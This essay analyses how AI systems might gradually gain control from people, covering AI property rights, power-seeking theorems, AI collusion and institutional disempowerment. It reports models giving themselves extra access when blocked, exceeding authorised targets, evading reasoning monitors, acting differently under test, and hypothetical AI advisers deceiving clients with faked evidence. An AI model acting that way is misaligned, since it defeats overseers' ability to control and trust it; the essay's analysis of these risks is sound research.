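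The example assumes that the attacker can't win outright. An AI system that could get 5 every year by taking everything would have no reason to settle for 3. Trade therefore protects people only while AI systems gain more from trading than from conquest. AI systems might keep trading even after they could do every job better than people, because hiring a person would free computing power for more valuable work. But the benefit of hiring people could be smaller than the value of the land and energy that people use.

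Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, similarly argues that AI systems with no lawful way to pursue their goals would have the strongest reason to rebel. He thinks systems that could earn money and own property would usually do better by compromising than by fighting, because war is destructive and they too would benefit from stable laws. He is also less worried than most people about a peaceful decline in humanity's share of wealth, because people could still become much richer than they are now.

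Property could also make it easier to hold AI systems accountable. If an autonomous agent harms someone and no person was negligent, the victim may have nobody to sue. An agent with its own money could pay compensation, and a court could punish it by cutting off its computing power. An AI Frontiers article compares this to fining a corporation, which works even though corporations are not conscious. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because fines on a corporation influence the people inside it. Nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would change an AI system's behaviour.

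### The case against

One objection is that these rights would remove the obstacle Grace describes and let AI systems start to out-accumulate people. AI Frontiers acknowledges this danger, although it opposes broad bans on AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre think that almost any rights for AI would lead to more rights, until people lost control. They would require every AI system to be registered and controlled by a natural person, and its decisions to be readable in court.

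Their disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is partly about which danger is greater. Property rights would give AI systems less reason to attack suddenly but would make it easier for them to gain control gradually. It is hard to get one effect without the other, because $10 would give an AI system little reason to keep the peace, while $10 billion would give it a good reason but also a great deal of power.

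If owners can reliably keep AI systems from accumulating wealth, granting them property rights gives AI systems an advantage they would not otherwise have. But a sufficiently powerful system might accumulate wealth without legal status, as AI Frontiers notes, by using hidden wallets or human helpers. In that case, legal ownership might be safer, because governments can tax and seize property more easily when they know where it is.

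Governments could also grant some rights and withhold others. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate. In a similar way, maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay a debt, although the ship has no right to own anything. A government could require a fund to pay for the harm an AI system does, without letting the system invest the money for itself. AI Frontiers suggests narrow bans as another option, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market.

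A government could compromise by limiting how much each AI system may own, but copying would undermine the limit. If the limit were $10,000, a million copies of one system could hold $10 billion between them. Copying would also weaken fines, since a copy with no debts could carry on the fined system's work. To enforce either the limit or a fine, the government would need to know which systems were pursuing the same goals and would share what they owned.

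## Would AI systems want to accumulate power, and would they act together?

Even if AI systems could keep what they earned, they would need a reason to keep accumulating resources for decades, and their efforts would have to not cancel out. AI systems that together owned most of the world would not control the future if they spent everything they had on competing with each other, or if each worked for a different person.

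### Why almost any goal gives a reason to want resources

The usual argument that AI systems would want power is called instrumental convergence. Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that some things help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. Agents with very different goals would therefore seek the same things. A system trying to win an election and one trying to cure a disease would both do better with a larger budget and by staying switched on, even if neither valued money or survival for its own sake.

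Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The machine might turn the whole planet, including the people on it, into computing hardware.

### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument mathematically. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function specifies the reward the agent receives in each state, and the agent always acts optimally for that function.

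Suppose such an agent can end up in any one of ten states, one of which is being switched off for good, and cares only about where it ends up. If a reward function ranks being switched off highest, swapping that top reward with the reward for any of the other nine states produces a function under which the agent should stay on. There are nine such swaps, so of all the ways to rearrange the rewards, nine out of ten favour staying on.

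Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over many reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and γ is a discount factor that measures the agent's patience. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can choose freely between two states has a power of 2/3.

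On the same assumptions, an agent that can choose freely among n states has a power of n/(n + 1). Nine options give 0.9 and 99 options give 0.99, so having eleven times as many options raises the agent's power by only 10%. Wanting some options is therefore very different from wanting as many as possible, unless a few rare states are worth far more than all the others.

The result also depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. If γ is zero, only the next step counts, so the number of options available later doesn't affect the agent's choice.

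Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone else. Their proofs assume that the agent can see everything relevant and never makes a mistake. Later theorems drop both assumptions, but they too concern what most goals would favour, not which goals training will produce.

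### Wanting power and wanting that much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this shows that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, as the case for catastrophe requires. That claim is much stronger than saying that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

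He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There is a reward function with those two numbers swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. His values didn't come from his upbringing at random, and an AI system's values don't come from its training at random either.

He also objects that the single "off" state could be replaced with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the logic of the theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland. If AI systems really would go there, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

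These objections are strong against reading the theorems as forecasts, but weaker against the everyday observation that having more resources usually helps. They are also weaker against the gradual route than the fast one, because on the gradual route no single AI system has to accept the disempowerment of humanity to reach its goal. Bales points out that many systems with narrow goals could together leave people without influence even if none of them intended it. But the systems would have to keep acquiring resources long after an ordinary task was finished.

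AI systems might accumulate power even without a strategic reason to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that the rewards people give AI systems often mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, someone who rewards an assistant for raising their bank balance might end up with an assistant that values the balance itself. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could give models a habit of seeking power even when it served no further goal. Such models might carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. Resources accumulated without a further purpose would contribute to AI systems gradually gaining control as much as resources accumulated strategically.

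### Goals that end too soon

Grace argues that only long-term goals make it worthwhile to take over anything. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game should not spend the time earning money to invest in better chess-playing. She notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems to plan that far ahead. Training for short tasks might still produce systems with very long-term goals by accident, but she knows of no clear reason to expect it.

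Defenders of the argument for catastrophe reply that a horizon of a few years is enough if a system could take over the world within a year. This reply works only for a fast takeover. In the earlier example of a 5-point growth gap, the wealth took 92 years to build up, so it would be of no use to a system with a five-year goal.

In a 2025 essay on when to worry about power-seeking, Carlsmith says people will want AI systems to do fairly long tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a pension. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems with unlimited time horizons, but thinks such horizons could arise by accident. For instance, an AI system might learn to avoid causing harm and count harm in the distant future as well.

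Some systems might not pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument assumes, however long-term those goals are. Grace describes a series of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees, ranging from a thermostat to a system that seizes every good opportunity to control the temperature, including buying research and building a mining empire. She expects customers to prefer something in between, because a system that pursues its goal by any available means will often do things its owner dislikes. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

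### What power costs

Grace also doubts that seeking vast power is a good way to achieve most goals. Controlling the universe would probably help her find good romance, for example, but taking it over would require so much effort and so many resources that it isn't worth considering. AI systems might find it easier than she would, but whether it would be worthwhile for them depends on how much easier. She imagines superintelligent systems trying to raise Amazon's market share within the law. In this scenario, people buy too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

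Carlsmith now thinks he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. An AI system may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. It would have to weigh what it would gain from success, how bad failure would be, how likely each is, whether it objects to the means, and how well it could do without seeking power.

Suppose a system rates success at seizing power as 100, failure as 0 and continued good behaviour as 80. It should try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If good behaviour is worth only 20 to it, a chance above 20 percent is enough. People can therefore make an attempt less attractive by making success harder and by giving AI systems more of what they want. Carlsmith argues that this calculation was unnecessary in the classic literature, where the imagined system was so powerful that it was almost certain to win.

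On the gradual route, the risk to an AI system depends on whether the accumulation is lawful. A system that is allowed to save and invest risks little by doing so, but one that has to hide its savings runs a small risk of discovery every year. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the system has about a 40 percent chance of staying hidden for 92 years. If it is 5 percent a year, the chance is less than 1 percent. Secret accumulation is therefore hard to keep up for as long as the gradual route needs, unless the money grows very quickly or a great many systems try.

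### Would a few accumulators be enough?

Grace's objections are about most goals and most systems. But if only a few systems kept accumulating, wealth would shift towards them, just as it does towards patient investors. Suppose a thousand AI systems begin with equal wealth. All but one spend everything they earn, and the other reinvests its 10 percent annual return. After about 69 years it owns half the group's wealth. If only one system in a million behaved this way, reaching half would take about 138 years. The typical AI system's motives would then matter much less than those of the most persistent one.

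This reply depends on the AI system that accumulates resources continuing to run, which is a strong assumption for software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had a successor by November. A model that saved money would have to pass it to a later model with the same aims, or find a way to keep running after its maker replaced it.

People also do much of the selecting. AI companies decide which models to copy, customers decide which to use, and both have reason to drop a system that keeps money for itself. As long as they can drop such systems, selection mainly favours systems that are useful to people. A system that accumulates money would spread only if it was also useful, if nobody noticed what it kept, or if it was already beyond people's control. An investor might also deliberately choose a system that never stopped making money, but the money would then belong to the investor.

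### What current models do

AI companies now look for signs of power-seeking before they release a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists convergent power-seeking among the company's concerns. Anthropic searched its simulated training tasks for any that would reward a model for pursuing goals far beyond the task, or in which gaining resources or influence would be a useful step. None scored highly. Anthropic also saw no sign during training that the model consistently pursued unexpected goals.

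But the model sometimes broke rules to finish difficult tasks, for instance by giving itself more access when it was blocked. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, because it was less certain after learning of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

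OpenAI has seen similar behaviour. In September 2026 it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct by AI models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). It also built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will exceed its permissions. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

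This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, since extra access helps with almost any task. But it isn't yet accumulation, because a model that breaks into a system to finish a job and then stops has gained nothing it can use later. A model that kept money, passwords or computing power after the job, when its instructions didn't call for them, would be better evidence for the gradual route.

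A lack of such evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months. It considers this very unlikely for its earlier models, because they weren't good enough at hiding their behaviour to avoid ever being noticed.

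In *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) asked models directly about the long-term future. They generally rejected bargains with rogue AI systems and preferred a world with several powers to one under a single dominant AI. But they were often willing for people to hand decisions over to AI if the gain in welfare was large enough, and some endorsed sabotage to prevent a threat from other AI systems. The test was small, costing less than $20 to run, and a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do with real money. Still, the answers suggest that a model might take control because it thought people would be better off, rather than out of greed.

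### Soldiers and coups

Even AI systems that wanted more resources might prefer to get them peacefully. In the online debate that followed Grace's essay, one commenter asked why AI systems would take over instead of working for people out of self-interest, in a market where people own most of the property. Seizing power would also keep getting harder as people's defences improved.

The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. A trained soldier with a sword and shield was dangerous, but a small group of civilians could beat him. Guns and missiles have made each soldier far more powerful. If the argument about AI applied to soldiers, one soldier should eventually be able to take over the world, but no soldier can take over even a small city alone. A coup needs a large part of the army. Most soldiers don't want one, and those who do have trouble trusting each other, because someone about to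 break an oath to the state may also break a promise to fellow plotters.

The analogy with soldiers is a good argument against expecting a single system to seize power just because it is very capable. It is a weaker argument against AI systems gaining control gradually, because systems that earned and saved separately would not need to act at the same time or trust one another. AI systems might also lack the loyalty that soldiers have to the society they guard.

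One defender of the argument for catastrophe replied that AI systems would probably collude at some point, but that collusion might not be the most important question. Even if AI systems stayed within the law, people could own everything on paper and still find it harder and harder to get what they wanted.

### Would copies stick together?

Copies of one model have an advantage over human plotters because they have all had the same training. Each can guess fairly well what the others would do in its place, so they could perhaps reach the same plan without communicating. Models from different companies may also be more alike than one would expect, since Gundlach found that they gave similar answers to many of his questions.

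But copies with the same aims are not always on the same side. Copies that all want more paperclips in the world can pool their money, because it doesn't matter which of them makes the paperclips. They are opponents if each wants its own client to win, like two copies of a chess program playing each other. In Project Deal, copies of the same Claude model haggled with each other on behalf of different employees, and in Andon Labs' games, the agents that agreed to fix prices soon undercut each other.

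Whether AI systems act together depends more on what their goals are than on how similar the systems are. Companies can therefore try to keep copies of a system from working together by giving them separate tasks and clients, and by monitoring what they send each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for agents that communicate with each other when they aren't meant to. Making AI systems more cooperative may not make people safer, because the ability to keep promises to people also helps AI systems keep promises to each other.

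### When does rivalry protect people?

Rivalry among AI systems would help people most while people still had something to offer. Suppose two AI blocs each hold 45 percent of the world's resources and people hold 10 percent, and any alliance with more than half can take what the others have. If the two blocs allied, they would have only people's 10 percent to divide. A bloc that allied with people instead would have the other bloc's 45 percent to divide with them. People would therefore be valuable allies, provided they acted together and their ally kept its word.

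If the blocs instead held 60 and 39 percent and people held 1 percent, the larger bloc could do what it wanted without anyone's help. People can therefore lose the protection they get from rivalry between AI systems when their own share falls, even if the systems are as divided as before.

Bales adds that AI systems would have more reason to trade peacefully while people could still retaliate with AI systems of their own. Once AI systems had little to gain or fear from people, they would have less reason to dominate people or bargain with them.

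Rivals can also do more harm to third parties than a single owner would. When fishing fleets compete for the same waters, each has a reason to catch the fish before the others do, and the stock can collapse faster than it would under one fleet. People have more bargaining power than fish, because they can own things and make threats. But if none of the competing AI systems valued what people value, the competition would decide only which of them used the land and energy that people needed. The outcome would be different if even a few powerful systems cared about people, since those systems could bargain on people's behalf.

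Carlsmith also argues that using some AI systems to keep others in check would fail if the systems joined forces against people, or if each stopped working for people and acted independently. In the second case, the systems would not have to agree on anything or even communicate.

AI systems could therefore gradually gain control without acting together, if enough of them wanted to accumulate power. If most powerful AI systems accumulated it for themselves and none cared about people, people would end up with too little to influence the future, even if the systems remained rivals. If only a few accumulated power, they would have to outlast human attempts to stop them and the loyal AI systems that people could use against them. Working together would help those few hide and share what they had, but they would also need goals that extended beyond a single task, because systems that cooperated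 only until a task was done would have nothing left to build on next time.

AI systems that are loyal to their owners would not gradually gain control by out-accumulating humans, whether they act together or compete. If they compete fiercely but each gives its winnings to its owner, the competition is between people, and the owners of the best systems win.

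## Could people own everything and still lose control?

If AI systems passed all their earnings to human owners, people would hold legal title to everything. But this formal ownership is different from effective control, which means deciding in practice what happens to the property. Shareholders who cannot follow a company's accounts still own it, but they have to take the managers' word for what it is doing. In one version of the argument, all of humanity could end up in that position, even if AI systems owned nothing and had no ambitions of their own.

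### Getting what people measure

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevented, and an investor can measure wealth on paper more easily than effective control over resources. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Christiano therefore expects it to make people much better at reaching measurable goals but to help them much less with the rest.

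Pursuing a measurable goal often helps achieve the real goal at first. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported burglaries will probably prevent some burglaries. But it can also lower the figure by making burglaries tedious to report, and an AI system that searches widely enough will find many such methods, including some that no person would recognise. Officials would see the figure fall in either case.

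Investors would have the same problem. In Christiano's story, they own shares in increasingly profitable corporations and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have succeeded. Someone who paid to replant a forest might receive convincing but false photographs, surveys and accounts from AI systems that had been trained to satisfy clients. This could happen even if the client still owned the land and no AI system wanted it.

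It is unclear how long this could last. In the comments on the essay, Christiano says people could probably train AI systems to avoid obvious harm such as killing, and that the trouble would come from facts too complicated for people to follow. He expects an outright takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. Carl Shulman, another researcher, considers the intermediate state unstable. He argues that people with AI that mostly did what they wanted would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, and that if they could no longer undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

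Other critics argue that nothing in the story makes the loss of control permanent unless AI systems resist correction, in which case the story is about AI systems seeking power. A reply to these critics would have to explain why people could not take back control from systems that were not trying to keep it.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) looks for the explanation in institutions rather than the goals of AI systems. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because none of them could work without people. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but the institutions' dependence on people may matter more. That dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

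Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because they have earned wages themselves. If AI replaced most labour, most people would lose the income they spend, and companies would turn to other customers, including AI-run businesses.

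This could happen without any company wanting it. A firm whose managers checked every decision would lose business to a faster one that let its AI decide. Students would have less reason to train for work that machines might soon do, so fewer people would be able to do the work or judge how well the machines did it. People might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

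States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that invested in education because they needed skilled workers, and both became democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. An AI-run administration and security force would remove most of these needs. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on work, a strike by half the workforce costs it 40 percent of its revenue. If those taxes provide only 5 percent, the same strike costs it 2.5 percent.

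Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments keep most citizens fairly comfortable but give them little say in how they are governed. These two countries suggest that a government can provide for its people without being accountable to them.

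*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, because it is a democracy and invests its oil money in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work. It shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, though it is weaker evidence that they could survive if the state no longer needed people at all.

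Culture has depended on people's minds to carry ideas and customs, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

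### How the loss spreads

Laws can restrain companies and public opinion can restrain governments, so a healthy institution may be able to correct a failing one. But institutions can also use their influence over each other to do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that grew rich by replacing people would likewise have more money to campaign against limits on doing so.

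Restoring people's control in one area can also weaken it in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy things again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If people asked the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, officials would gain more power over what citizens read and believe.

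*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control begins in culture, because culture shapes the values people use when they vote and regulate. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted election results, but its only source for this is a 2014 book chapter. The economy seems a more likely starting point, because a company that replaces workers with AI can save money immediately, while values usually change slowly.

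Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each institution. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer, but most activity serves AI operations | People cannot afford enough land, energy or food |
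| State | Elections continue, but AI systems write and carry out most policy | People live under laws they cannot understand or challenge |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins | AI-made content overrides people's own judgement |

The milder cultural outcome would resemble the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of their artists produce more elaborate work and reach larger audiences, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

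Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from their chance of regaining it. People who had handed most decisions to AI but kept the skills, legal powers and physical means to reverse this would be much safer than people who had kept only the legal powers.

### Delegating instead of being outbid

Competition drives gradual disempowerment, just as it drives the route in which AI systems out-accumulate humans. Whoever relies on more capable AI gets ahead of whoever does not, and people's influence shrinks over years. But here AI systems' intelligence matters because it gives people a reason to delegate to them, not because it wins them resources. An AI system that drafted better laws than any legislator would influence the law because legislators chose to use its drafts.

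Several obstacles to the gradual route therefore do not apply. The AI systems would not need legal personality, a hidden bank account or a goal that lasted a century, and owners could lose control even if they collected every dollar their systems earned. However, people would have to keep delegating decisions until they could no longer take them back, and they could change course at any point before then.

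Loyal AI might help people keep control. If everyone had a faithful AI representative, the representatives could warn people about the danger and negotiate limits. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors said that even this might fail, depending on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. The author imagined several states in an arms race, each with superhuman diplomats. The diplomats might find a treaty that people had missed, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or reject a deal for fear that it would weaken their own side later.

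### Could people live on what they own?

Matthew Barnett, who also favours property rights for AI systems, argues that people would not need to work to live well. Retirees already live on savings, investments and public pensions. In a lawful society, people could likewise live on land, businesses and shares, and trade with AI systems for whatever they needed. Barnett adds that each person is already powerless against everyone else combined, but most people do not live in fear, because the law protects them. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argues that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite to exploit one person.

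Retirees' property is safe for reasons that might not carry over to AI. The police officers and judges who protect it have parents and expect to grow old, and retirees also vote. An AI police force would have no personal stake in protecting people's property. It would do so only if its training and instructions made it, and people who could no longer follow what it was doing would struggle to check whether it did. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people could become too weak to preserve their property rights.

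Retirees also claim only a modest part of what an economy produces. If people owned an entire AI-run economy and contributed nothing to it, whoever commanded the police and army could gain far more by taking their property than by taking retirees' property today. But people could live well on a small part of such an economy. If it produced 10,000 units and people needed 100, supporting them would take only 1 percent of output. A ruler or AI system that cared about people even slightly might gladly provide that, but people would then depend on its goodwill rather than their rights.

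Several groups in history kept their property or income after they stopped being useful. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Beren Millidge, whose essay Kulveit and colleagues cite, concludes that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. Barnett uses the same example to argue that losing power need not be a disaster, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people gained. The two conclusions are compatible, since Millidge is writing about power and Barnett about welfare.

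Japan's samurai, a warrior class that lived on hereditary stipends, did worse. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, and three years later it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid less. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them.

In medieval England, Jewish moneylenders held their wealth under the king's protection. The Crown taxed them until they had little left, and Edward I expelled them in 1290. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites the economist Yoram Barzel's study of how medieval rulers confiscated Jewish lenders' wealth.

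The samurai and the moneylenders both relied on a government that stopped needing them. English aristocrats had more protection, partly because they sat in Parliament and had decades to move their money into other businesses. These cases suggest that people's property would be safest if they kept some political and military power and the change was slow enough for them to adapt. They do not show that every owner who stops being useful loses everything, and none of these owners could design whoever enforced their property rights, as people might be able to do with AI.

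Even if the law protected property perfectly, rising prices could leave owners unable to afford necessities. For example, an investor might receive $50,000 a year and spend $20,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If the investor's income grows by 5 percent a year, but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy so that these necessities cost 10 percent more each year, the necessities will cost more than the whole income after about 20 years.

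The same *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a city and have loyal human representatives. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then paying rent ruins them. People could protect themselves by owning the land they live on and the power stations they rely on, as well as shares, but they would still need a government that kept taxes on that property low.

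Barnett also thinks AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that a world in which they flourished alongside humans who were comfortable but less powerful could be good.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People usually resist when a new technology threatens them. They form movements, go on strike and demand laws, and their reaction changes what happens next. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a reaction so strong that the expectation of superhuman AI is enough to redirect or stop its development. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

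Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks opponents of AI may be better organised, because AI threatens highly skilled professionals. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls companies and public debate more tightly.

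These examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and weaving stayed mechanised. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of both movements were often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that gradual disempowerment could still happen. His criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but people could also lose a violent struggle.

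Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it becomes dangerous. Jedlička thinks they assume this too easily. Their disagreement depends partly on when people resist. People's anger should grow as machines take over more work, but their power to disrupt the economy by striking should shrink. If anger is proportional to the share of work that machines do, a, and the power to disrupt is proportional to the share that people still do, 1 − a, then the pressure people can exert is

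a(1 − a).

The pressure is greatest when machines do half the work, and nearly two-thirds lower when they do 90 percent. This is only a rough illustration, and it leaves out votes, which could remain effective at any level of automation if officials still obeyed the results.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that relies on AI. Visible crises repeatedly draw money and experts away from long-term planning, so officials become less able to question the AI's recommendations, and they hand over more decisions to it. Without countermeasures, human capacity in the simulation falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Letting people formally contest AI decisions and reserving some government attention for important but less visible problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it.

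The simulation shows where such a loop would lead if it were as strong as Sahoo assumes. It doesn't help much in deciding whether a backlash would break the loop, which is Jedlička's point. Sahoo proposes that governments be inefficient on purpose, by protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring people to deliberate over major decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be hard to maintain, because the more burdensome they are, the more a company or country could gain by evading them.

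### Opposition and delegation in 2026

Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. In October, AP-NORC published its poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

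Meanwhile, people have continued to delegate to AI. They can think it is moving too fast and still find it too useful to avoid. In the AP-NORC poll, 21 percent of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November elections. This gives AI systems some influence over what voters know, though it is far from letting AI decide how they vote.

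In late November, AI leaders argued in public over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, but did not name Anthropic. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

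This dispute is evidence that people would discuss their gradual loss of control, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop it. It is easy for a company to say that humans should stay in charge, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all offer agents that make decisions for their users.

Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a single car, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is made up of such tasks. A city might let AI run its buses, schedule its repairs, assess its taxes and draft its budget, each for a good reason. Its council could end up with little left to decide, even though it never voted to let AI govern.

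### Measuring lost judgement

Delegating a decision does not always mean losing control of it, since people rely on doctors and plumbers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure when reliance on AI becomes harmful. They used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

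The most common severe problem was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Even a low rate could affect many people. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk, that would be 800,000 severely risky conversations a week. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, and the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

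These figures describe individuals and don't measure whether companies and governments still respond to people. To measure that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how complex legislation has become. But Sharma and colleagues found a possible reason for the problem to grow. Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than average, so a company that trained its models to earn approval could end up training them to weaken people's judgement.
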